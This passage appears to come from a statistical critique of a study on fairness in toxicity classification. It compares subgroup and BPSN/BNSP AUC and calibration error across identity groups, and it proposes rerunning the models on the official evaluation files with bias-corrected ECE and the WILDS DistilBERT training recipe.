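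The unchecked comments are unlikely to have caused these differences, because every identity's BPSN AUC uses much the same background. Subgroup AUC, which uses no background, shows the same pattern. It is about 0.76 for comments that mention white or Black people, and at least 0.90 for those that mention male, female or Christian identities. The classifier is therefore worse at telling toxic from harmless comments within the white and Black subgroups. The order also agrees with results for the balanced model in *WILDS*, which made the most false positives on comments about Black and white people. Greater disagreement among raters over the labels for these comments could still contribute to the pattern.

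Reweighting's improvement in BPSN AUC is also credible, since paired intervals exclude zero for all eight identities and AUC doesn't have ECE's upward bias. But reweighting also lowered BNSP AUC for white mentions from 0.948 to 0.830, so toxic comments that mention white people more often score below harmless background comments.

The gaps in overall error rate need more caution. ERM's error rate for white mentions was 19.9 points above the background's, or roughly 25% compared with 5%. But about a third of the comments in the white group are toxic, compared with about 7% of the background, and toxic comments are harder for this kind of model to classify. A model that missed 45% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones in every group would match the background's error rate and still have a gap of nearly 12 points for white mentions. More than half of the reported gap could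 therefore come from the group's higher share of toxic comments. Separate false positive and false negative rates would show how much of the gap this share explains.

### The rerun that would settle the rest

Testing on the two official evaluation files could remove much of the uncertainty without training a new model. The study appears to have used only the main training file. According to TensorFlow, the evaluation files contain 42,870 comments that raters checked for identity, and they come from different articles than the training comments. At the study's rates, they should include about 790 comments that mention Jewish people and 2,600 that mention white people.

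Running the three existing models on these files would reduce the noise in the Jewish group's ECE from about 0.077 to 0.025, so a true gap near 0.134 would be easy to distinguish from noise. If 3.8% of harmless comments about white people still scored above 0.99 under reweighting, that would be about 67 comments instead of seven. The same run could also give the share of harmless background comments scoring above 0.99, this time using only comments that raters had checked.

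The analysis should also correct ECE for its bias. In simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, the most effective correction for well-calibrated models shrank all the measured errors by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus noise would produce the measured average. For perfectly calibrated models, it removed between half and two-thirds of the bias, depending on how the curve was drawn. The corrected error is exactly zero when the measured error is no larger than noise alone would produce, so applying the correction within each resample allows an interval to include zero. The method needs an error estimate for each point on a smooth calibration curve, which standard software provides. The resampling should keep all comments on the same article together.

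Testing whether the results for reweighting and Group DRO apply beyond these particular models would require new training. The *WILDS* training split has 108,121 comments that mention an identity, whereas the study's training set probably had about 14,300. With so few of these comments, reweighting gives some of them very large weights, and the model may memorise them, which could explain its extreme scores. *WILDS* also provides a tested recipe for DistilBERT: a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the study's starting rate, with up to five passes through the data, early stopping and five random seeds. If Group DRO still got worse with abstention under that recipe, the conflict with Jones and colleagues would be much harder to attribute to one unstable training run.
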